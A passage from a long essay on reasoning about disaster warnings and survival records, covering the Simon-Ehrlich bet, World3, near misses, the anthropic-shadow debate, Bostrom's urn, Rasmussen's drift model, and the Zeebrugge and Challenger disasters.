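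In 1980 Simon offered to bet on any raw materials over any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of the five metals together fell by 36%. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

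The result depended a good deal on the starting date, because 1980 came at the end of a long boom in commodity prices. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports that Simon would have won eight of the ten decade-long bets starting in the 1980s, but only four of the ten starting in the 1990s. These twenty bets are not independent tests, because bets that start a year apart share nine years of prices.

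Longer records haven't settled the matter. By one count, Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets between 1900 and 2007. By another, which runs to 2019 and leaves out war years, Simon would have won about 70%. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* compares prices in 2024 with earlier ones for all the metals except tungsten. Only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980, which favours Simon slightly at best. Only copper and nickel cost less than in 1900. Whether copper has become more expensive therefore depends on the starting year.

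None of these results suggests that the world is running out of metals. The record is good evidence for Simon's claim that people adapt when prices rise, but only weak evidence that he would win any particular ten-year bet.

Ehrlich and Simon's bet on metal prices is no evidence about things that have no price. Nobody owned the ozone layer, so no price rose as it thinned, and manufacturers had no reason of their own to replace the chemicals that damaged it. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide levels and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each side had chosen the kind of measure that suited its theory. Life expectancy measures how people are doing now, whereas most of Ehrlich and Schneider's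 trends were closer to measures of stress.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, which became a bestseller. It used a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food production, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. In the standard run, growth continues until resources become too costly to extract, and industrial output, food and population then fall steeply during the 21st century. When the group doubled the resources, pollution caused a collapse instead. Other runs, with strict limits on population and industry, avoided collapse.

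The book's standard run did not show the world running out of resources before 2000, although people often cite the book as a failed prediction that it would. The dates the run gave for its turning points are only now arriving.

Several researchers have compared World3 with what has happened since. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington checked four scenarios against world data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade and declines follow, but only one ends in a collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst. But Herrington found that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

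*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data better. The recalibrated model overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, as in the standard run, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. A shortage of resources causes the collapse in the standard run, so the danger differs between the two comparisons.

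Critics have questioned what such comparisons can show. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who also recalibrated World3 in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, acknowledged that researchers cannot easily check some of its most important quantities, including non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, which end growth in the model. The Seneca Effect blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* argues that data from the Covid years may have distorted the 2024 recalibration. Economists objected from the beginning that World3 had no prices and so could not represent the search for substitutes that Simon described.

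A more basic difficulty is that the scenarios mostly resemble one another while growth lasts, and so far the data come mainly from that period. World3 described half a century of growth quite well, which is an achievement for a model from 1972. But the collapse follows from the model's assumptions about limits, which remain largely untested.

### The count of false alarms

Individual cases can support almost any view of warnings, so it would help to count them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to do this for regulation. Most of its case studies describe harms that governments allowed to continue despite early warnings, such as lead in petrol and mercury poisoning. So do most of those in the agency's first report, which included asbestos and the collapse of fisheries in Canada and elsewhere. For the first report, the agency looked for cases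 in which precautions proved unnecessary and found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

For the second report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm. They compared each accusation with the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated because of the supposed danger and later evidence had shown that the danger did not exist.

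Only four of the 88 met both conditions. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or no government had regulated at all.

Hansen and Tickner began with a list of complaints about regulation, so four in 88 is the rate at which those complaints were justified, not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. Their definition also keeps the number low. It excludes baseless scares that regulators ignored, which were also false warnings, and cases in which the science remains open, although some of those dangers may not exist. The agency generally favours precaution, which is another reason to examine the categories. However, critics of regulation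 had reason to choose their best examples, and most of these did not hold up.

The millennium bug, which the agency's first report suggested as a case for later study, shows how hard the sorting can be. Many computers stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that these computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the work was unnecessary, although these countries used a lot of the same software, which others had already repaired.

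### How much to discount the next warning

Suppose someone examines 100 past warnings and finds that 10 of the disasters happened. This record alone does not show that the next warning has a 10% chance of coming true, because both of the histories in the table would produce it.

| Outcome of 100 warnings | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster happened | 10 | 10 |
| The danger was never real | 85 | 40 |
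| An invention removed the danger | 5 | 20 |
| People heeded the warning | 0 | 30 |
| Chance of disaster if people ignore the next warning | 10% | 40% |

In history B, the 30 disasters that people prevented would have happened if they had ignored the warnings, so ignoring the next warning carries a 40% risk of disaster. If no invention arrives in time either, the risk rises to 60%. Someone who saw only the warnings' 10% success rate could not tell which history had produced it. If a government in history B stopped heeding warnings because so few had come true, it would end the preventive action that was the main reason for the low rate.

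Even a good forecaster of rare disasters will raise mostly false alarms, but this doesn't excuse every failed warning. The famines Ehrlich forecast did not arrive on the scale he predicted, and neither luck nor rarity explains why he was so confident. Forecasters deserve less attention each time their date passes and they set a later one without changing the argument.

Failed warnings are most informative about a new warning when the process that prevented the earlier disasters would also have to prevent the new disaster. A prediction that the world will run out of copper deserves scepticism because higher prices have repeatedly led people to find more of a metal or a substitute for it. Crookes's remedy did not yet exist in 1898, but he could state exactly what chemists needed to invent and roughly how long they had. The ozone layer had no price, and until 1974 nobody was looking for a remedy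 because nobody knew of the danger. A century of wrong predictions about metals and wheat would not have helped anyone estimate how much chlorine or bromine the ozone layer could withstand.

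## What surviving so far shows about the margin

People who doubt a warning often argue that the disaster has never happened. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the major powers have owned thousands of them for most of the 81 years since.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war between major powers is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through n years without a war is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the observed record a chance of less than 5%. The largest value that remains is

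p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3 divided by the number of years. For 81 years it is about 3.6%. If the count starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, it is 3.8%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without disaster | Chance of 4 years without disaster | Chance of disaster in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 99.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 96% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 86% | 84% |
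| 10% | 0.02% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 53% | practically zero | 5% | practically certain |

The record is compatible with a yearly risk of war of 0.1%, which would mean a 5% chance of war within 50 years, and just compatible with a yearly risk of 3.6%, which would mean an 84% chance. The record is about 18 times as likely under a risk of 0.1% as under 3.6%, but only about twice as likely as under 1%. Ruling out every risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of peace.

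The test also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3.6%. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares this mistake to misreading a medical test. A negative result should make a doctor think the disease less likely, but if the disease was almost certain before the test, it may still be the most likely diagnosis. Likewise, someone with strong independent reasons to think nuclear war likely should be less worried after 81 years without one, but perhaps only slightly.

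New technologies have much shorter records. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 53%. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of getting through four years without one would still be about two in three.

Natural dangers are different because humans have a record of surviving them for about 200,000 years. Thomas discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who found that surviving this long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000. That is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but it does not cover anything people invented last century.

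### When the risk changes

The formula assumes a constant risk, which is hard to defend during a fast transition. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster was 0.5% for 77 years and then jumped to 10% for the last four. The chance of 81 years without the disaster would be 45%, almost the same as with a constant risk of 1%, so we can't tell the two histories apart from the record. But the chance of disaster over the next ten years is 65% if the yearly risk is now 10%, and about 10% if it is 1%.

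A society's survival so far limits how high its total past risk could plausibly have been, but gives little information about how that risk was spread over the years. If most of it came recently, the yearly average greatly understates the present danger.

A clean record is also an incomplete test of a safety margin. In a proof load test of a bridge, engineers know how much weight they put on it. A society that has survived for 81 years has survived every shock that happened to occur, but usually nobody measured how much of the margin the largest one used up.

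### The anthropic shadow

The arithmetic so far treats survival like any other observation. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because if everyone had died, nobody would be left to examine the record. They call this bias an observation selection effect.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the idea to events that would destroy the Earth. They argued that life's survival here for nearly 4 billion years doesn't by itself show that such events are rare, because observers will always find that their own species has survived, however dangerous the universe is. In a short *Nature* article the same year, they argued that the Earth's survival might not even rule out, at 99% confidence, that a typical cosmic neighbourhood loses all its life every 1,000 years.

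*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that tend to eliminate observers. The "shadow" refers to the histories that can't be observed because nobody is left to look back.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) contains the basic model. Suppose 200 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption during some period, and a planet's inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 100 planets have no eruption, and their inhabitants survive. The other 100 have an eruption, and inhabitants survive on 10 of them. So 110 planets still have observers, and only 10 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which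 is 5.5 times as high.

In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it,

share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The gap between this share and P widens as catastrophes become deadlier. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, every surviving planet will have had none, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and colleagues therefore thought that past frequencies deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly cause human extinction.

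### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas accepts the calculation about the planets but rejects the conclusion. In his example, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and any eruption may end all life. Jack, who lives many generations after the beginning, knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to estimate how often they happen. The geological record shows him that eruptions came before a certain share of the generations. Thomas argues that Jack should take this share as his estimate, just as someone who has flipped a coin many times should take the share of heads as an estimate of the chance of heads.

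Thomas argues that Jack has two pieces of evidence, and the shadow argument accounts for only one. Given that life survived, Jack should expect few past eruptions even if the true risk is high. But life's survival is also evidence, because it is much more likely if the risk is low. Thomas shows that the two effects exactly cancel.

We can check the cancellation with Ćirković's numbers. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations and compares two possible true risks, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

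| Evidence | How strongly it favours one risk over the other |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 generations | 281 to 1 for the low risk |
| Given survival, there was only one eruption | 3.9 to 1 for the high risk |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the low risk |

Getting exactly one head in 11 coin flips is also 72 times as likely with a 1 in 11 chance of heads as with a 1 in 2 chance. The shadow argument uses the second row but not the first.

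Thomas adds a Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where life faces no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But they know the same things about the Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason why they should disagree about the volcano. People should judge the risk by the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other.

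The comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading for a similar reason. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their survival is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence for the diet. The shadow argument depends on humanity resembling the first group, but Thomas argues that it resembles the second.

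*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, reached the same conclusion and tested it with a game. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives must play again, with either gun. If survival provided no information, it would not matter which gun the player used next. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games, so ignoring the evidence of survival can be fatal.

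A commenter on the post objected that observers only see the cases in which they survive, so they should calculate as if their survival were certain. The commenter later withdrew the argument. According to the post, a successful defence of the shadow would require a very large number of inhabited planets, and people would have to reason as if they were a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. The second assumption is hard to justify because nobody has a good way to define "the same point" for an alien species.

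Thomas's own argument also has a disputed step. A fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live. Some philosophers think this number affects how likely a given person is to exist at all, or at a particular time, and that people should adjust their probabilities accordingly. Thomas prefers to set probabilities equal to the known chances, as people do with coins, without relying on a theory of why one happens to be oneself. Burock (2025) supports him on different grounds in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing that selection problems can affect any set of things and that ordinary probability theory already has methods for them.

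The case for Thomas's position seems strong, but the dispute makes little difference to estimates of nuclear risk. If a nuclear war had a 90% chance of leaving people able to study the record, the shadow argument's correction would raise the highest yearly risk compatible with 81 years without a nuclear war only from 3.6% to 4.0%. The main weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short.

### Two nuclear near misses

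Some years without a nuclear war were more dangerous than others. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. Near misses may therefore provide information that a count of peaceful years leaves out.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was severe. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, the captain thought a war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced. Other submariners have questioned Orlov's account.

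People who trust the safeguards can point out that the captain did not fire, and that another senior officer, Arkhipov, was there to restrain him. Those who credit luck can reply that the Soviet navy had sent four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov could be on only one.

The second case took place on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow. Tension was high because three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that a satellite had detected one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

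The Petrov incident can also look like a case of the system working. The Soviet Union had put a person between the computers and the leadership, and that person caught the error. Even if Petrov had passed on the alarm, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders, and that another officer would probably have reported an attack.

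Officials have disagreed about the role of luck too. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) lists several who credited luck with the peaceful end of the 1962 crisis or other nuclear crises, including Dean Acheson, then an American envoy, and Nikolai Leonov, who was responsible for Cuba at the KGB. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, rejected luck as an explanation until later in life. By then he had learned that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons during the crisis, which American planners had not known about. The political scientist Scott Sagan accepts that luck played a part but warns against overstating it, because many other factors also shaped the crisis.

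A sensible way to judge between the two readings is to ask whether whatever stopped the disaster would be there next time. A rule that requires radar confirmation would apply on every shift, while Arkhipov's presence depended on a personnel assignment. Engineers can sometimes answer the question directly for machines, because they can examine a bomb's switches in a way that nobody can examine a frightened captain's decision. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Drollette recounts that McNamara later told Pentagon officials that "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross", there was no nuclear explosion.

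### Why counting near misses is not enough

Counting near misses seems an obvious way to learn more from a short record. *Nuclear Roulette* (Drollette, 2016) describes several. In one, a radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. In another, a failed 46-cent computer chip put American bombers and missiles on full alert.

The US military has said for years that there have been no more than 32 serious accidents with the weapons themselves, and none caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident had the same chance of causing one, the 95% test would rule out any chance above about 9%. But the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the official list is inaccurate and leaves out important events (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, 2023).

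If there were really 100 accidents, the limit would fall to about 3% per accident, but accidents would also have been three times as common, so the limit on the yearly risk would hardly change. A longer list of near misses helps only when someone can estimate how close each event came to disaster, and people disagree about that in the cases of B-59 and Petrov.

The number of recorded near misses also depends on whether people report them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when it put less emphasis on safety. A fall in reports may therefore mean that an organisation has become less careful.

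### Experiments on near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed clearly from the rating after a failure. NASA itself had been reassured when space shuttles kept returning with damaged seals.

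Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen described another of the team's experiments in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on with a severe sandstorm forecast. All of them knew that a storm would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About 75% of those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without this information.

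That last detail matters because it can be reasonable to feel safer after surviving. Thomas's Jack, for example, should lower his estimate of the risk as the generations pass. But the participants with the rover had already been given a number for the risk, and they did not dispute it. Dillon and Tinsley likewise conclude that near misses make a situation feel less dangerous without necessarily changing the probability that people assign to failure.

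Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied more familiar decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the first study, about 100 MBA students and people interested in risk imagined having just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). One group received no information about earlier near misses, another learned of one the year before, and a third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Participants then decided whether to buy flood insurance.

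People who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. In the second study, they were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that experts on risk and natural disasters showed the same effect as members of the public.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that the wording of information about a near miss changed people's choices. Participants made riskier decisions when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

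Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than those who learned of none or of one with vivid signs of harm. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Reactions also depend partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used the answers of 298 people to develop a ten-question scale of how readily someone reads near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience, and the scale helped predict their reactions to a new scenario.

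Most of these decisions were hypothetical, and real behaviour has not always followed the same pattern. Dillon's *Close encounters* mentions a field study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave. In a real evacuation, people also see the approaching storm, the official orders and what their neighbours are doing, and these may outweigh the memory of a storm that missed them.

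The experiments still give us reason to distrust the feeling of safety that follows a lucky escape, but they can't show whether a particular near miss was luck. If Petrov's superiors had excellent safeguards that nobody needed to use, describing 1983 as a war that almost happened would make people more cautious but less accurate.

### Bostrom's urn

Each of these records concerns a known danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what the record implies about technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have drawn many without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since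 nobody has had a reliable way to check the colour before drawing.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only states have managed to build a bomb. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A single angry person could have destroyed a city. This turned out to be physically impossible, but the first scientists to study nuclear fission did not know how hard a bomb would be to make.

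How much comfort should people take from the harmless draws? Suppose there have been 1,000 major inventions, none of them a black ball, and that each was a random draw from a very large urn. The answer depends heavily on what someone believed before the first draw. If every possible share of black balls seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws, after n harmless ones, is

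m / (n + m + 1).

The chance of drawing a black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50%. Suppose someone else initially saw a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and otherwise thought every share of black balls equally likely. After the same 1,000 harmless draws, they would put the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 2,000. Both people reasoned correctly from the same record, and their estimates differ because they started with different assumptions.

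In both cases, a long run of harmless draws is evidence that black balls are rare, and Thomas's argument suggests that people should not dismiss this evidence merely because they had to survive to count the draws. But the calculation gives a risk per invention, so if AI doubled the pace of invention, the yearly risk would double even if black balls were no more common.

The more serious problem is that inventions are not random draws. People tend to invent first what their existing tools make easy, and later inventions build on earlier ones and can be far more powerful. We can learn little from the spinning wheel and the steam engine about what someone could do with an engineered virus. New inventions can also make old ones less dangerous, as a vaccine does, so the colour of a ball depends partly on what else people have drawn and on how well they govern its use. Bostrom allows for this when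 he calls a black ball destructive "by default".

People may also take decades to find out whether an invention is harmful. Someone counting harmless inventions in 1960 would have included CFCs, which were later found to damage the ozone layer.

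## Why a shrinking margin may show no sign

CFCs damaged the ozone layer unnoticed because nobody had thought to look. A safety margin can also shrink unnoticed while people are watching the system closely. Backups may absorb each failure, managers may treat damage that the system survived as proof of its strength, and people who know about a danger may keep quiet.

### Backups that absorb each failure

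Jens Rasmussen was a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety for several decades. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that pressure to save money had been moving the organisations behind disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl towards an accident for a long time. He did not think the disasters were coincidences of unrelated mistakes.

His model pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one of them the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last the work is unsafe. Work moves through this space as follows:

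1. Instructions never cover every situation, so people keep trying small variations in how they do a job. Rasmussen compares this to the random motion of molecules in a gas.
2. Managers favour the variations that cost less, and workers favour those that take less effort.
3. Both preferences push the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the boundary of safe operation.
4. If someone crosses that boundary and cannot get back, there is an accident.

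People notice lower costs and easier work almost immediately. They often can't tell that they are nearing the boundary of safe operation, because hazardous plants have several layers of protection and an accident happens only if they all fail at the same time. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, contrasts this with driving through Paris in rush hour, which people survive because they see the effects of their mistakes right away and correct them. A technician who leaves a standby pump disconnected sees no effect, and may leave it that way for months.

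Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each out of order 1% of the time. All three are out together one millionth of the time. The company then cuts back on inspections, so a fault that used to last one day lasts ten. Each barrier is now out of order almost 10% of the time, and all three are out together roughly one thousandth of the time. The plant has no more faults per year than before, but it is about a thousand times as dangerous.

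If something tests the barriers once a week, the average wait for an accident has fallen from about 19,000 years to about 19. The plant still has a 77% chance of avoiding one for the next five years, and if it does, its accounts for those years will show only the savings. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the barriers fail independently, when the same budget cuts may weaken all of them. Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from preventing a few of them.

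Smooth running can add to the false confidence. In 1986 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American trade association, argued that a nuclear plant's high availability was an indirect measure of its safety. Rasmussen replied that high availability was necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also pointed out that a separate safety department has no visible results when it succeeds, so it is among the first to face cuts when money is short.

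### The ferry at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin.

An investigator could have blamed him alone, but Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several places. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier. Trucks carried excess loads and the company let too many passengers on board, which made the ship even less stable. Managers had moved the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked. Managers also pressed the crew to hurry.

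Each of these decisions probably seemed reasonable to the person who made it. Its danger depended on what people in other departments had done, and nobody knew about all of it. Rasmussen thought that in such cases preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident, because some other ordinary slip would have set it off later.

According to evidence given to the public inquiry, the company's ships had sailed with their doors open at least five times before. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had refused.

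### Visible boundaries or wider margins

Widening the margin may help only partly, because Rasmussen expected people to use up much of any margin they received. He mentions radar and anti-lock brakes, which people can treat as a reason to travel faster. If the improved system also fails more abruptly once someone crosses the boundary, it may end up less safe than the old one. Safety campaigns counter the tendency to use up the margin only while they last.

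Rasmussen preferred to find the boundary, make it visible and let people practise working near it. He thought this could be safer and more efficient than requiring a large margin that would erode unpredictably. The light that the ferry captains wanted would have made one boundary visible. He suggested an index for chemical and nuclear plants that would alert managers whenever a condition assumed in the original risk analysis no longer held.

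Better measurement can therefore help a lot against hidden erosion, provided that it tracks the state of the barriers and not just the number of accidents. But a visible boundary covers only the dangers that somebody has identified. If people work right up to it, as Rasmussen's argument about adaptation suggests they might, they leave no margin for unknown failure mechanisms, which engineers' safety factors are partly meant to cover. A society probably needs both better measurement and a margin for unknown dangers.

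A society would also have difficulty finding the boundaries of safe operation. Rasmussen thought analysts could find them for power and process plants, which have a stable structure and well-understood hazards, but that doing so for less structured systems was still a research problem. Fast technological change makes the boundaries harder to find, because technology changes faster than management and management changes faster than law. He reported that American regulators typically needed 6–10 years to write adequate detailed safety rules. By then, the rules may describe the safe limits of a technology that companies no longer use.

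### The shuttle's safety factor of three

The *Herald*'s captain could not see the doors from the bridge, but NASA's engineers had inspected and measured the kind of damage that eventually destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, that were supposed to contain it at a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

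The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It describes how gas had eroded the seals or blown past them on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of a seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

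Feynman explained the error with a bridge. Engineers might design a bridge to hold three times its expected load without any beam cracking. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing, because it was designed not to crack at all. Likewise, the O-rings were designed not to erode. The erosion showed that something nobody understood was happening in the joint, so nobody had reason to expect the erosion to stop at a third of the radius next time.

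NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its central formula was a curve fitted to data. In the formula, erosion increased with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, because that exponent fitted best. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others were half as high, so if the model predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two thirds would have been no surprise. The strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty, added more uncertainty. A ring could also leak without eroding all the way through.

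Officials also took comfort from the flights that had come back safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. By the 95% test from the nuclear example, the 24 successful flights before it rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. As Feynman pointed out, the managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, so those successes could not settle the disagreement. Other evidence favoured the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had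 failed. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that management had never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until someone solved the problem. It also found that cost had been NASA's main concern when it chose Thiokol to build the boosters. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four companies for design, development and verification.

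More measurements of the same kind would probably have made little difference, since every damaged ring that held could count as another success. Comparing damage with launch temperature would have helped much more. The four coldest earlier launches had all damaged the rings, but only three of about twenty warmer ones had. The temperature on *Challenger*'s last morning was close to freezing. Thiokol's engineers argued the night before against launching in the cold, but their evidence left out most of the flights without damage, which made the link with temperature hard to see.

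### When damage may count as margin

A cracked machine can still be safe. Feynman discusses the example of the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. A cracked blade takes time to break, and an operator who knows how much time could reasonably treat that time as extra margin. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft engines, was considering rules that would allow this. Engineers would need a known model of how cracks grow, thoroughly tested materials and operating conditions within their experience. The shuttle's engines met none of these requirements.

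NASA apparently began with the FAA's usual rule, which requires two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the certified engine will. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds, adjusted for power level, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two.

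If anyone objected, officials pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that was 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Finally, some people proposed counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, which would have meant that no engine had ever failed.

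Feynman conceded that regular inspections might catch every crack in time, but he objected that NASA had changed its standard to fit the results without learning how fast the cracks grew.

### Is drift visible only after an accident?

Critics can object that investigators find drift towards danger because they already know an accident happened. Rasmussen himself provides some evidence for this when he writes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly. It is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule after any accident. Investigators would also find broken rules in companies that never have an accident, but they rarely look there.

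Suppose investigators find signs of drift in 90% of the organisations that have had a major accident. How strongly this suggests that drift causes accidents depends on how common the same signs are in organisations that haven't had one. If 60% of those organisations also show them, finding the signs raises the odds of an accident by a factor of only 1.5. Accident reports can't supply the second percentage because they cover only organisations that have had accidents.

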